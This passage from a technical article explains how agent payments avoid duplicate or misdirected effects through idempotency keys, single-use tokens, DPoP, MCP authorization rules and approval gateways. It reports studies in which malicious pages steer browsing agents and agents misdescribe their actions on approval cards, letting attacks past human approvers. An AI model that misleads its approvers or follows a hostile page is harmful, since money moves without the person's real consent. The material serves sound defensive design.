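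The comparison with the simpler versions is somewhat one-sided, because they lacked the protection under test. Removing single parts of the full runtime is more informative. Without reconciliation, no effects were repeated, but the runtime couldn't determine the outcome in any of the 100 known crashes after an effect. Without the reservation and completion records, no effects were repeated either, because the service still honoured the keys. But in all 170 relevant trials the service had carried out an action that the runtime had no finished record of, and the runtime recovered in only 200 of 300 trials, compared with all 300 for the full version.

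A later test in which the reply was lost or delayed gave similar results. The full runtime repeated no effects in 100 trials, while each simpler version repeated effects in 66. Some of the repeats were harmless, such as writing the same value to a ticket twice. None of the simpler versions repeated a change of case status, because the service checked the old status first and refused the second request.

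Preventing duplicates and finding out what happened are therefore separate tasks, although one request can do both. With reconciliation switched off, Song Xu's runtime reported an unfinished action as ambiguous instead of sending it again. If a service returns the original result for a repeated key, a runtime could resend the request with the saved key and get the outcome from the reply. It would still need a separate query if the key had expired or the service had stored an unclear error.

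None of the faults included a request that took effect after the runtime had checked for it. In this experiment, the runtime could therefore safely rely on a query that found no payment, but with a late commit, the payment could still go through after the query. The experiment also reused saved responses, so it didn't test a model that rewords its call after an error.

The full runtime had about one-seventh of the throughput of the simplest version. It completed 3 actions per second instead of 21 on Windows, and 42 instead of 319 on Linux. The median action on Windows took about 91 milliseconds longer. This slowdown could be a serious problem for a system that makes thousands of small changes, but probably not for an agent that pays a few invoices an hour.

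The runtime also did not mark an action as finished until it had saved the evidence. When Song Xu injected errors into the evidence-saving step, 75 of 100 actions stayed unresolved. For a payment, a person would then have to find out whether the money had been sent.

The study is a preprint by a single author, Song Xu, who built both the runtime and the simulated service. The thousands of trials reuse the same 24 cases, so they provide much less evidence than thousands of separate cases would, and the results from the two platforms aren't independent replications. Xu hasn't published the code or the full records with the paper.

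### What does the Model Context Protocol promise?

Many agents reach their tools through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a standard for connecting models to external software. An MCP server, the program that offers the tools, can label a tool with idempotentHint to indicate that repeating a call with the same arguments has no additional effect. According to a Model Context Protocol (2026) blog post, the default is false, so a harness should assume that an unlabelled tool is unsafe to repeat.

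The label is only a hint, and the protocol doesn't enforce it. Model Context Protocol's *Record Class McpSchema.ToolAnnotations* warns that such labels may not describe a tool's behaviour faithfully, and that clients should never base decisions about tool use on labels from untrusted servers. A harness could reasonably rely on the label to retry automatically if its operator controls the server, but not if the server is unknown. The label also covers only calls with the same arguments, so it doesn't apply to a reworded retry, and it doesn't specify how long the server remembers a call.

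The Model Context Protocol has no standard argument for an idempotency key. In March 2026, MarlzRana's *wip* (2026), a proposed change on GitHub, pointed out that tools could be marked as idempotent but clients had no standard way to give them a key. It would have added an idempotencyKey parameter to every tool call. The proposal is now closed, and the parameter is not in Model Context Protocol's *Key Changes* (2026), which lists the changes in the 28 July 2026 release. The changes listed since then concern client metadata and the repair of a field that the release dropped by mistake.

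The July release also makes a lost reply harder to recover. Earlier versions let a client reconnect to a broken response stream and collect the messages it missed. The new version removes this feature, so a client has to resend the request with a new request ID. The server therefore can't use that ID to recognise the second payment request as a repeat.

Under the Model Context Protocol's transport rules, the server should treat a closed stream as a cancellation and stop work as soon as practical. But the server can't stop a payment that has already gone through, so after a broken connection the agent still doesn't know whether the supplier has the money.

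An optional extension for long-running tasks partly helps. The server returns a handle that the client can use to check the task's progress. If the reply containing the handle is lost, the client can't check the task, and it can't find the handle by listing existing tasks because the new version of the extension removed that function.

The release also changes how a server gets more information, such as a person's confirmation. The server now replies that it needs input, and the client resends the original request with the answer. A payment tool therefore receives the same request twice in normal use and must pay only after the second. If the reply to that second request is lost, the client may send a third, and the tool needs its own identifier to detect that it has already paid.

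Tool authors can add an idempotency key as an ordinary argument. In slides for an MCP developer conference, Munjal recommends this for every tool that has an effect. The caller creates the key before the first attempt and reuses it for every retry, and the server saves the key in the same transaction as the effect. But the model normally fills in a tool's arguments, so it also chooses the key unless the harness sets it. The model can then make the same mistakes as GPT-5.6 Luna.

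The harness can replace the model's key with its stored one if it can identify the argument that holds the key. Tools may give that argument different names, such as "idempotency_key" or "request_id", so a developer has to configure each tool separately. A standard argument would let one harness protect calls to every tool that supports it. Li argues that protocols such as MCP should add a standard argument, a status query for every action that changes something, and documented limits on how long a request can stay in progress.

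## How do nonces and single-use token identifiers stop a replay?

An idempotency key helps an honest agent repeat a payment request without paying twice. A replay is a different problem, in which somebody copies the approval token or the whole signed request and sends it again. A service can refuse such copies by accepting each identifier only once. In a JWT approval token, that identifier is the jti field.

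### What makes a token single-use?

A token becomes single-use only when the service records the identifier (the jti field) of each token it accepts and refuses any token whose identifier is already recorded. Jones and colleagues require issuers to choose jti values that almost never appear on two tokens, but they don't require services to check them.

Suppose the approval token for the invoice expires five minutes after the issuer creates it. When the token arrives, the payment service goes through four checks:

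1. It verifies the issuer's signature, which fails if anybody has altered the token.
2. It compares the expiry time with its own clock. Jones and colleagues allow a tolerance, usually of no more than a few minutes, because clocks differ.
3. It confirms that the token names this service as its audience.
4. It inserts the issuer's name and the jti into a table with a unique constraint. If the database rejects the row, the service has seen the token before and refuses the request.

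The insertion has to be a single step, as with idempotency keys, and it should come after all other checks. If the service recorded the jti first, anybody who knew it could send a forged token with the same jti, and the service would then reject the agent's real one. The service should also catch ordinary mistakes, such as a missing invoice number, before the insertion, because otherwise a malformed request would use up the person's approval.

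### How large does the record get?

The service can delete an identifier once its token has expired, because any copy will then fail the expiry check. Suppose a service receives 200 tokens a second, each valid for 300 seconds, and allows 60 seconds of clock tolerance. It has to keep each identifier for 360 seconds, so it stores 200 × 360 = 72,000 identifiers at a time. At 100 bytes each, they take up about 7 megabytes.

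This assumes the two clocks agree. If the issuer's clock runs 60 seconds fast, the service accepts each token for up to 420 seconds by its own clock, and the record grows to 84,000 rows. A service doesn't need to work this out in advance if it deletes each row at the token's stated expiry time plus the tolerance.

Long-lived tokens require more storage. With tokens valid for 24 hours, the same service would have to remember about 17.3 million identifiers, or 1.7 gigabytes. If a token had no expiry time, the service would have to keep its identifier permanently, and the JWT standard makes the expiry field optional too.

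Deleting a jti is safer than deleting an idempotency key, because the service refuses an expired token whether or not it remembers the jti.

### Two servers, two records

Large services run many servers behind one address. Suppose servers A and B each keep their own record of used jti values. The agent's token reaches A at 10:00:00. A finds no earlier use, records the jti and pays the supplier 500 dollars. At 10:00:05 a copy of the token reaches B, which also finds no earlier use and pays another 500 dollars. Because each server accepts the token once, ten such servers could make ten payments from one token.

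To prevent this, the servers can share one table, or the service can route every request with a given jti to the same server. Copying A's new rows to B in the background only shortens the period in which a second use succeeds. If the shared table becomes unreachable, the servers must refuse all tokens, which is safer for payments, or accept them without checking for reuse.

A restart can cause the same problem on a single server that keeps its record in memory. The server can prevent this by refusing every token issued before the restart, with some allowance for clock differences.

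### Tying a token to a key

A record of used identifiers doesn't help if a thief uses the token before the agent does. Most access tokens are bearer tokens, which a service accepts from anybody who presents them. *OAuth 2.0 Demonstrating Proof of Possession (DPoP)*, by Fett, Campbell and colleagues, describes a way to restrict a token to one client. DPoP extends OAuth, the common standard for letting a program act on a person's account.

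The client creates a private key, which it keeps secret, and a matching public key. The issuer ties the token to the public key. With each request the client sends the token and a new proof, a small JWT that it signs with the private key. The proof contains:

- its own jti
- the HTTP method and the address of the request
- the time when the client created it
- a hash of the access token
- a nonce from the server, if the server has supplied one.

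Somebody who finds only the token in a log can't use it, because they can't sign a proof, but somebody who copies both the token and a proof can send them to the same address while the proof is fresh. Fett and colleagues therefore require servers to accept a proof only for a limited time, preferably seconds or minutes. They describe recording each proof's jti as very strong protection but leave it optional, because servers behind one address may not share a record.

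Software libraries may also leave this check to the developer. Authrim's *DPoP Validation*, the documentation for one such library, lists the signature, method, address and time among the library's checks. The application has to handle replay protection with the jti. If the developer added nothing, the service would accept the same proof repeatedly until it got too old.

In DPoP, the jti serves as a nonce in the usual sense, since the server can refuse to accept it twice. The field called "nonce" instead shows that the client signed the proof recently, and the server may accept the same server-issued value in many proofs. Without it, somebody with access to the client could sign proofs dated in the future and use them elsewhere. Fett and colleagues give the example of a bank employee who prepares proofs on a bank computer and later uses them on another machine, outside the bank's audit controls.

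DPoP restricts who can use a token, but not how often. An agent with the private key can sign a hundred proofs, each with a new jti, and send a hundred payments with one access token. If the person approved only one payment, the service has to record the use of the token as well as each proof. Malicious code running inside the harness could also get proofs signed, even if it couldn't extract the key.

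### Which parts of the request does the signature cover?

A DPoP proof doesn't cover the request body, which usually contains the amount and payee in a payment request. Nor does it cover the general headers or the query string (the part of an address after a question mark). Encryption between client and server normally prevents tampering, but many companies decrypt requests at a gateway and pass them on internally. An attacker who controlled that gateway could replace the payee's account number, and the proof would still be valid. Fett and colleagues accepted this limit to keep DPoP simple, and they allow developers to add further signed fields.

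IETF's *HTTP Message Signatures* describes a more flexible alternative, in which a signature covers "one or more portions" of a message and the signer lists which ones. To protect the body, the client puts a hash of it in the Content-Digest header and signs that header. The service then recomputes the hash from the body it received.

This works only if the service enforces it, because a signature can be valid and still cover very little of the request. UCP's *Message Signatures*, part of the draft Universal Commerce Protocol for purchases by AI agents, requires a service to treat a request as unsigned if the signature omits the body or another required part. Lohe and Allen's *Securing agentic commerce* gives an example, for an agent browsing a shop, of a signature that covers only the host and path. That is reasonable for a request without a body but would be inadequate for a payment.

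| Part of the request | DPoP proof | UCP's default signature | Lohe and Allen's browsing example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Method (read, create and so on) | Signed | Signed | Not signed |
| Host and path | Signed | Signed | Signed |
| Query string | Not signed | Signed if present | Not signed |
| Body | Not signed | Signed if present | No body |
| Idempotency key | Not signed | Signed if present | No key |
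| Creation time | Signed | Optional | Signed |

A signature over the body depends on its exact bytes. If a proxy changes the spacing in the JSON, the hash no longer matches and the service rejects a legitimate request. UCP therefore forbids intermediaries from changing the spacing.

### Nonces in agent payment schemes

Lohe and Allen work at Cloudflare, a network company that checks traffic for many websites. Visa developed its Trusted Agent Protocol with Cloudflare so that merchants can distinguish approved shopping agents from other bots. An agent signs its request with an HTTP Message Signature that includes a nonce, a creation time, an expiry time and a tag for browsing or paying. Cloudflare confirms that the current time is between the creation and expiry times and that the nonce is not in a cache of recently used ones. It also checks the tag and verifies the signature.

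Visa's *Trusted Agent Protocol* promises that each request is "valid only for a single use". To enforce this, the cache has to keep each nonce for at least as long as the signature is valid, which is an hour in Lohe and Allen's example, and every server that might receive a copy of the request needs access to the same record. Lohe and Allen don't explain how Cloudflare meets either condition. They list the nonce check before the signature check, which is safe if Cloudflare stores a nonce only after verifying the signature.

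Visa also uses the nonce to tie the parts of a message together. According to Mastercard's *Level 2 Agentic Commerce*, the signed object that identifies the consumer repeats the nonce from the message signature, so a merchant can detect an identity taken from one message and attached to another. Mastercard's list of tests for merchants includes the same kind of nonce check for payment credentials.

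UCP's default signature has no separate nonce, and the signed idempotency key is supposed to stop replays. If an attacker resends a captured purchase, the merchant only returns the stored response. The attacker can't change the key, because that would invalidate the signature. If the merchant's store of idempotency keys fails, the merchant must refuse the request with status code 503.

UCP requires the merchant to store idempotency keys for only 24 hours, although it recommends 48. The creation time is optional in the default signature, so the signature may have no expiry. An attacker could therefore capture a signed request on Monday and send it again on Thursday, after the merchant has deleted the idempotency key. The signature would still verify, because it remains valid until the signer withdraws its public key, and UCP recommends replacing public keys only every 90 days. The merchant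 could then treat the copy as a new request, although the state of the order might still prevent a second purchase, for example if the checkout session is already complete.

UCP also has an optional form of signature compatible with Web Bot Auth, the scheme that Visa's protocol builds on. This form requires a creation time and an expiry time, and recommends a nonce. Under the specification, an idempotency key doesn't substitute for a nonce in this form.

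Signatures and expiry times can't replace a record of which identifiers have been used. *Zero-Trust Runtime Verification for Agentic Payment Protocols* (Lan, Kaul and colleagues, 2026) describes how AP2, a protocol for agent payments, relies on signature verification, explicit binding and expiry. A copied message can pass all three, because it is identical to the original and may arrive before the expiry time.

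### When an honest retry looks like an attack

A service refuses a request that repeats a nonce but answers one that repeats an idempotency key. If the service has only single-use tokens, an honest agent can get stuck after a lost reply because the service will refuse its retry.

Suppose the harness sends a request with the approval token. The service records the jti and pays the supplier 500 dollars, but the reply gets lost. Thirty seconds later the harness resends the request with the same token, and the service refuses it because the jti is already recorded. The supplier has been paid the right amount, but the agent has received a timeout and then a refusal, so it could easily report that the payment failed. The agent would get the same refusal if the service had crashed after recording the jti but before making the payment.

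OAuth's single-use authorization codes have long blocked some legitimate retries as well as replays. When a person allows a program to use their account, the authorization server gives the program a short-lived code, which the program exchanges for an access token. The server must refuse a second exchange of the same code, and OAuth's core rules recommend that it also revoke any tokens already issued for that code. If the server's first reply is lost, a legitimate retry therefore fails, and the server may revoke the token that the program never received. The person then has to authorize the program again.

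Fett and colleagues point out that even this strictness can fail when an authorization server runs as several copies, because some copies may not yet have a record that a code has been used. An attacker who finds the code in a log can exchange it before those copies are updated. DPoP can prevent this by tying the code to the client's key, so that nobody else can exchange it.

Refresh tokens, which a program uses to get new access tokens, can cause a worse failure. Many servers rotate them, so each use returns a new refresh token and retires the old one. If the reply with the new token gets lost, the client has only the old one to retry with. The server can't distinguish this retry from a thief's attempt to use the retired token, so it usually revokes the current refresh token as well. An agent that works unattended overnight could lose its access because of one lost reply. Some servers accept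 the old token for a short grace period so that the client can retry, but a thief could also use it during that time.

### A new nonce for each message, one key for each action

A service can tell these cases apart if the client creates a new nonce each time it sends the request but keeps the same idempotency key. Fett and colleagues recommend the first of these practices for DPoP, where a client should create a new proof for every retry, even if the operation is safe to repeat.

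For the invoice, the harness would resend the request at 10:00:30 with the original idempotency key and a new signed nonce. The service would accept the nonce, find the key and return the stored success message. An attacker who copied either message couldn't sign a new nonce, so the service would refuse the copy.

The table compares four designs for the case where the services keep their records correctly, the approval token is still valid, and the copy arrives while the service still has a record of the first message.

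| Design | Honest retry, because the first request never arrived | Somebody resends a copied message | Lost reply, so the harness resends |
|---|---|---|---|
| One nonce, reused for the retry | Pays once | Refuses the copy | Refuses the retry, so the harness doesn't learn the outcome |
| New nonce for each message, no key | Pays once | Refuses the copy | Pays twice |
| One idempotency key, no nonce | Pays once | Doesn't pay again, but may send the stored reply to the attacker | Pays once and returns the stored reply |
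| New nonce for each message, one key | Pays once | Refuses the copy | Pays once and returns the stored reply |

The last design also works if the attacker is faster than the agent. Suppose an attacker holds back the first request, and the harness resends it with a new nonce and gets the invoice paid. When the attacker releases the first request, the service has no record of its nonce, but it recognises the idempotency key and doesn't pay again.

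The signature has to cover both identifiers. If the idempotency key were unsigned, as in an ordinary DPoP request, anyone able to alter the held-back request could give it a new key, and the service would pay again. UCP's optional form meets this requirement when the client includes the recommended nonce.

The approval token also needs a slightly different rule, because the harness presents it again with the retry. The service can store the idempotency key beside the token's jti and accept the token again only with that key. The token then permits one action instead of one message. If a retry arrives after the token has expired, the service could still return the stored reply to a client that proves it holds the right private key, since this doesn't move any money, but it shouldn't start a new payment.

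This arrangement can still fail if the model rewords its call. UCP compares the hash of the whole body, so even a changed note causes a 409 error. It also tells clients to create a new idempotency key whenever they change the body. An agent that followed this rule after a lost reply could pay the supplier twice. The harness should therefore resend the saved body unchanged and sign it again with a new nonce.

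### Before or after the payment?

The service also has to decide when to mark the approval token as used. If it marks the token before the payment and then crashes, the invoice stays unpaid and the token can't be used again. If it waits until after the payment, a crash in between leaves the token looking unused, and a retry can pay the supplier again. Two copies of the request that arrive together could also both pass the check. For a 500-dollar payment, marking the token first is usually better because the worst outcome is an unpaid invoice.

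As with idempotency keys, a single transaction avoids this choice if the money moves within the service's own database. If a bank makes the payment, the service can reserve the token for a particular idempotency key, then send the instruction, and mark the token as used when the bank confirms the payment. After a crash, the token stays reserved until the service finds out what happened. The service should release it only if the bank confirms that the payment didn't go through and can't go through later.

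A message's nonce is simpler to handle than an approval token's identifier. The service should record the nonce as soon as the signature and the other checks have passed. If the service then crashes, the harness loses nothing, because it can sign another message with a new nonce, though it can't create another approval token by itself.

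## What stops an approval from being used on a different target?

A record of used identifiers prevents one service from accepting an approval token twice, but separate services usually keep separate records. If the payment service and the payroll service both accept the token for the 500-dollar invoice, neither finds an earlier use in its own record, and the supplier can get 500 dollars from each. The token therefore has to specify both which service may accept it and what the person approved there.

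### A token that reaches the wrong service

A service must reject a JWT whose aud (audience) field names only other services. Jones and colleagues specify that the comparison is case-sensitive, so "https://pay.example.com" doesn't match "https://Pay.example.com".

Suppose one issuer creates tokens for both a payment service and a payroll service. The token for the invoice names the payment service and permits its holder to send money, but a configuration error makes the harness send it to the payroll service. Without an audience check, this happens:

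1. The payroll service verifies the signature, which is genuine.
2. It confirms that the token hasn't expired.
3. It finds no earlier use of the jti in its own table and records it.
4. It sees that the token permits sending money, and pays 500 dollars out of the payroll account.

With the check, the payroll service compares the aud field with its own name after the second step, finds no match and refuses, so no money moves. The harness can still present the token to the payment service, which hasn't received it yet.

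The audience (aud) field is optional, so a carefully designed service also rejects tokens without one. Two regional endpoints that share an audience name can both accept the same token. If they keep separate records of used tokens, as Adyen's regions do for idempotency keys, the token works once at each endpoint.

Audience restriction also limits what a dishonest service can do with the tokens it receives. The operator of an invoice-scanning tool can see the bearer tokens that agents send it, and could use them to make payments if they were valid everywhere. The payment service refuses tokens that are restricted to the scanning tool. DPoP also protects against this theft, because the operator can't sign with the agent's private key.

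### How the issuer learns which service to name

The issuer can restrict a token to one service only if it knows which service the client intends to use. OAuth requests already include a scope, such as "email" or "channels:write", but a scope usually describes the kind of access, not where the token will be used. *Resource Indicators for OAuth 2.0*, by Campbell, Bradley and Tschofenig, defines a "resource" parameter for the service's address. The issuer should then restrict the token's audience to that service, and can return the error "invalid_target" if it doesn't recognise the address.

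In one example, a program wants access to a person's calendar on one service and their contacts on another. The person authorizes both at once, but the program first asks for a token for the calendar service only. The issuer returns one that names that service, has the scope "calendar" and lasts an hour. Later the program uses its refresh token to get a second token for the contacts service. The calendar service therefore never receives a token that could give access to the contacts. The refresh token still covers both services, so the program has to guard it more carefully than either access token.

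A single token for an invoice archive and a payment service would save a request but grant more access than two separate tokens. Every scope in a token applies at every service the token names, so a token with the scopes "read" and "pay" permits four combinations, although the agent may need only two. Either service could also use the token at the other. Campbell and colleagues encourage clients to name only one service per token.

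The address can also identify one customer's part of a shared service. If a bookkeeping company serves many businesses from "https://books.example.com", a token for that address might let one business reach another's records. Issuing the token for "https://books.example.com/acme" instead would prevent this if the service checks the whole address. An interface could also give every supplier its own address, so that an audience could name a single supplier. But Campbell and colleagues recommend normally using the interface's base address, so most tokens will cover everything behind it.

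A client may get a broader token than it asked for, because the issuer may translate the address into a more general name. McGuinness and Hanson (2026), in *OAuth 2.0 Resource Parameter in Access Token Response*, propose that the issuer repeat the resource in its reply, so the client can notice a mix-up before it sends the token. Their draft dates from March 2026 and had an expiry date of 2 September.

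### The Model Context Protocol's rules

An agent may be connected to many MCP servers run by different companies, which makes it easier to send a token to the wrong one. Model Context Protocol's *Authorization* (2026), part of the July 2026 release, requires the client to include the resource parameter in both the authorization request and the token request, even if the issuer doesn't support it. The client must also never send a server a token from any issuer but that server's own.

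An MCP server has to confirm that each token was meant for it, and it must answer an invalid token with status code 401. It also must not pass the client's token to another service, according to Model Context Protocol's *Authorization Security Considerations* (2026). For example, if the server's "pay invoice" tool needs to call a bank, the server has to get a separate token from the bank's issuer, because the agent's token names the MCP server.

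Model Context Protocol's *Security Best Practices* explains the ban with the confused deputy problem, in which somebody gets a program to use its legitimate authority on their behalf. If an MCP server accepts a token meant for another service and forwards it, the next service may wrongly trust it. An earlier edition, from 2025, adds that clients could bypass rate limits, request validation and monitoring, and that the MCP server could no longer tell its clients apart. If a payment were disputed, the company might then be unable to tell which agent had requested it.

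A separate token for the bank solves these problems, but it shows only that the bank trusts the MCP server. The bank can't tell from the token which payment the person approved. If the MCP server mixes up two customers' requests, the bank receives a valid token with the wrong instruction.

Dissanayaka (2026), in *The Anatomy of MCP Authorization*, describes the July release as turning lessons from audience confusion and confused-deputy failures into firm requirements, but the June 2025 edition already banned forwarding tokens. Authorization is also optional in the protocol. Servers that run on the agent's own machine and communicate through standard input and output should not follow these rules, and should instead take their credentials from the local environment. An agent that pays invoices through such a local tool may therefore have no audience check between itself and the tool.

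### An audience doesn't name the payee

Suppose the person approves a 500-dollar payment to Northgate Paper for invoice 1042, and the model confuses that supplier with Northgate Plumbing. The token has a genuine signature, hasn't expired, names the payment service and has never been used, so the service pays Northgate Plumbing. It also marks the token as used, so Northgate Paper can't get its money until the person approves another payment.

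A scope doesn't help, because "send payments" covers both suppliers. Scopes can also accumulate during a session. When an MCP server requires another permission, the client requests a new token with that permission and all the earlier ones.

The approval therefore has to name the action and its target as well as the service:

| Part of the approval | Example | What it prevents |
|---|---|---|
| Service | The payment service | A payment by the payroll service |
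| Action | Send one payment | A change to the supplier's bank details |
| Payee | Northgate Paper, account ending in 4417 | A payment to Northgate Plumbing |
| Amount and currency | 500 US dollars | A payment of 5,000 dollars |
| Record | Invoice 1042 | A payment for a different invoice from Northgate Paper |

The service has to compare each part of the approval with the request. Adding a "payee" field to a JWT isn't enough, because Jones and colleagues tell services to ignore fields they don't understand unless the application requires otherwise. A service that doesn't recognize the field would accept the token for a payment to anyone. The issuer and the service need to agree on the fields in advance, and the service should refuse any token that lacks one of them.

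*Approve What, Exactly?* (Kodathala, Pollishetty and Cargill, 2026) compares agent approvals with the European rules for remote payments, which link the payer's authentication code to the amount and the payee. The payer must see both, and changing either invalidates the code. OpenAI's payment allowance, described earlier, also names the merchant but sets only a maximum amount, so a 500-dollar approval would still allow a 400-dollar payment to that merchant.

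The person also has to see the same target that the service will check. Kodathala and colleagues found a gap between the two in AP2, the agent payment protocol. AP2 matches payees by the merchant's identifier, which prevents one merchant from passing as another when the payment runs. But its sample approval card shows a name that the merchant chooses, so two merchants can look identical to the person. If the person picks the wrong one, every later check will hold the payment to that merchant.

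### When a name comes to mean something else

An approved request can lead to a different target if the target's details change before the agent sends it. Suppose the person approves the payment to Northgate Paper at 10:00. The request contains only the supplier's name, and the payment service looks up the bank account when it receives the request. At 10:20 somebody changes the account in the supplier's record. At 10:30 the agent sends the approved request unchanged, and the money goes to the new account. Comparing the approved request with the one sent would not reveal the change.

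One remedy is to look up what the name refers to before the person decides, and to put the result in the approval. For the invoice, that would be the account number. For software, it could be a fingerprint computed from the code, because a label such as "latest version" refers to something new after every release. A permanent identifier such as "supplier 88" protects against a renamed or duplicated supplier, but not against a new bank account in supplier 88's record.

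Another remedy is a conditional write, which a service carries out only if the record is still in the state that the client expects. In HTTP, the service can label each version of a record with a tag, and the client returns that tag in a header called If-Match. For example, the person might approve marking invoice 1042 as paid:

1. At 10:00 the harness reads the invoice and receives the tag "v7". The person sees this version and approves the change, and the harness stores the tag with the approval.
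2. At 10:20 a bookkeeper changes the invoice's status to "disputed", and the tag becomes "v8".
3. At 10:30 the harness sends its change with the tag "v7". The service finds that the current tag is "v8", returns status code 412 and leaves the invoice alone.

The service has to compare the tags and write the change in a single step, or the bookkeeper's edit could happen between the two. This would also prevent the error described earlier, in which an agent's retry overwrote a correction and marked a disputed invoice as paid.

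After a 412, the harness shouldn't automatically retry with the new tag, because the person approved a change to "v7" and has never seen "v8". But if the harness's own first request changed the tag and the reply was lost, its retry still carries "v7" and fails. So the harness should read the invoice first and ask the person only if the approved change isn't there.

If-Match applies only to the record at the request's address. A payment request usually creates a new record, so the header can't detect a change in the supplier's bank details. The service could accept the expected version of the supplier's record as a separate field, much as Shopify does with the expected stock level. If it offers no such field, the harness can send the approved account number instead. If the service accepts only a supplier identifier, the harness can reread the supplier's record just before paying, though somebody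 could still change the record in the short time between the two steps.

### A gateway that executes only the approved call

In October 2026, Kodathala and colleagues tested how much it helps to tie an approval to one exact action. They built a gateway called ASU (Agent Step-Up), which sits between an agent and its tools and holds the credentials for them. An approved payment goes through four steps:

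1. The agent sends its tool call. The gateway converts it into a standard form that lists the type of action, all recipients and all arguments, and computes a fingerprint of that form.
2. The gateway creates an approval card from the standard form and shows it on the person's phone. The agent's own explanation appears separately, with a label saying that it may be false.
3. If the person approves, the phone signs a value computed from the fingerprint, an approval identifier and a nonce.
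4. The agent returns with the approval identifier. The gateway marks the approval as used and executes the call that it stored in the first step.

If the agent sends the arguments again and they differ from the approved ones, the gateway returns a 409 error and does nothing. A model that rewords the payment note would get this error too, so the harness should send only the identifier. When the gateway can't execute the action itself, it can issue a short-lived token with the fingerprint, an audience, an expiry time and a jti, which the service then checks.

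Kodathala and colleagues compared nine modes of the same gateway, ranging from no approval to the full design. The modes included a "yes" in the agent's chat, a one-time code, and an approval for the whole session. A simulated approver looked at the main fields of each card and missed certain differences at rates the researchers assumed. They ran 20 trials for each combination and counted the actions that took effect in a simulated ledger. The table gives the share of trials in which an action the person hadn't approved went through.

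| What happened after the approval | Approval for the whole session | Other modes that tie the approval to the call | ASU |
|---|---|---|---|
| The agent used a spent approval again | 100% | 0% | 0% |
| The arguments changed before execution | 100% | 0% | 0% |
| A file link came to point elsewhere | 100% | 0% | 0% |
| A permission for similar actions was stretched to a new recipient | 100% | 20% | 0% |

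The one-time code also failed in every trial where the arguments or the link changed, because it doesn't refer to any particular call.

In the last row, the person had agreed to "allow similar" actions in future. ASU then lets the amount (up to a limit) and some free text vary, but never the recipient, account, file path or web address. The other modes created a new card for the new recipient, and the simulated approver overlooked the change in 20% of trials. The 20% comes from the assumed error rate, so it doesn't measure how often real people would miss the change.

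When an approver accepted 30% of cards without reading them, stretched permissions succeeded in 70% of trials with ASU, compared with 30% for a simpler mode that had the same card but no "allow similar" option. A person who carelessly grants a standing permission also approves its later uses. For payments, a separate approval each time is safer unless the person reads the terms of the standing permission closely.

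The gateway executes only the stored call, so it can't execute a different one. This design explains most of the result; twenty trials without a failure would be weak evidence on their own, since a 95% interval for the true failure rate would reach about 17%. Kodathala and colleagues also used Tamarin, a program that searches for flaws in security protocols, to prove that each execution matches an approved action and that no approval causes two executions. The proof that executions match approvals assumes that the person decides from the card and not from the agent's explanation. No real people took part in the experiments.

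That assumption matters when an agent misdescribes its action. In a separate test with 609 pairs of user tasks and attacks, an approver who compared the card with the task let 54% of attacks through when the agent wrote the card and 3% when the gateway created it. An approver who believed the agent's explanation let 54% through with either card, but this fell to 5% when the researchers removed the explanation from the gateway's card.

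Kodathala and colleagues also examined ten existing agent runtimes. They were able to test eight approval mechanisms to see whether someone could change an action after it was approved. Three prevented this, one partly prevented it, and four allowed it. In five, an approved action ran twice if the runtime returned to an earlier saved state. A developer who adds one of these approval steps to a payment agent therefore has to test what runs after approval, including after a restart from saved state.

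### Checking again before the click

Agents that work through a web browser need a different check, because their actions are clicks on pages that can change at any moment. In *The Verifiable Action Card*, Irshad, Mughees and colleagues (2026) built a browser that reads the recipient, amount and destination from the form it is about to submit. It ignores the labels on the page and the model's description, since a malicious page can influence both. It shows these values on a card outside the web page, where the page can't alter them. After the person approves, the browser reads the pending action again and submits it only if it still matches the card.

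In September 2026, Irshad and colleagues reported testing five open-weight models on 24 scenarios, using the server's own records to determine whether each attack had succeeded. With the card, no attack succeeded on any model. Without it, the success rate across models was 68% to 100% according to their abstract, but 80% to 100% according to their introduction. This discrepancy makes the size of the improvement uncertain but doesn't affect the conclusion.

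The agents completed 78% of legitimate tasks, and the card never blocked a legitimate action. The other tasks presumably failed for reasons unrelated to the card, such as a model failing to navigate a page. A simulated person made the decisions, as in the ASU experiments, and 24 scenarios can't cover the variety of real websites.

The final check compares the card with the form in the browser, not with the server's records. If the form contains only "supplier 88" and somebody changes that supplier's bank account after the approval, the form still matches and the browser submits it. To catch the change, the service would have to compare the current bank account, or the current version of the supplier's record, with the one the person approved.

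## Can one approval be spent twice when every token is single-use?

One approval can lead to two payments if the issuer keeps a record of used tokens but not of the approvals behind them. Xu and colleagues described this problem, called semantic replay, in August 2026. Suppose an agent uses the single-use token z1 to pay invoice 1042 for 500 dollars, but the reply gets lost and the agent asks for authorization again. The issuer creates another token, z2, for the same approval. The payment service has no record of z2's ID (its jti), so it pays another 500 dollars.

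A record of used jti values shows only whether somebody has used a particular token. It doesn't connect z1 and z2 to the same decision, so keeping the record longer or sharing it between servers doesn't help. An idempotency key would help if the harness sent the same one with both tokens, but not if it created a new key for each token.

Checking that the approval is still in force doesn't help either, because using an approval doesn't withdraw it. *Temporary Authority, Permanent Effects* (Santos-Grueiro, 2026) describes a check that a service makes when it applies a change. If a separate service holds the approvals, that service can issue a reservation that expires and works only once. But the check doesn't use up the approval, so a developer who wants the approval to be single-use has to declare that separately. Otherwise the approval service could issue a second reservation for the same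 payment, just as the issuer created z2.

A simple remedy is to attach the single-use value to the approval instead of to the token. In lecture slides from UT Austin, each approval contains a fingerprint of the intended action, the approver's identity, a 15-minute expiry and a nonce that the program accepts only once. If z1 and z2 both carried that nonce, the service would reject z2. But like any nonce, it would also block a legitimate retry. CapLease, a system built by Xu and colleagues, avoids this by recording each approved action's progress.

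### What counts as one approval

To count the uses of an approval, the issuer needs an identity for it that doesn't depend on any token. Xu and colleagues call this the authorization instance and write it as

α = (σ, e_u, b)

- σ is the action, including the person it is for, the operation, all its arguments and the target.
- e_u is the confirmation event, meaning the one occasion on which the person said yes.
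- b is the number of times the action may happen.

In the invoice example, σ is a payment of $500 to Northgate Paper for invoice 1042 on this person's behalf, e_u is the press of "approve" at 10:00, and b is 1.

CapLease stores the agent program, the session and the task separately from this identity and uses them to restrict who may use the approval and where. If the session were part of the identity, an agent that crashed and started a new session would get a new approval to use.

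Xu and colleagues then set three limits:

- **Issuance:** the issuer makes at most b uses available.
- **Admission:** the runtime lets at most b uses begin.
- **Effects:** the action takes effect at most b times.

Creating z2 breaks the issuance limit. Admission needs its own limit because two programs could hold copies of one valid authorization and start at the same time. Effects need a separate limit because a payment that started once can still reach the service twice.

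### How CapLease spends an approval

CapLease keeps its records in a ledger, a durable database, with one slot for each permitted use. Every slot goes through three states:

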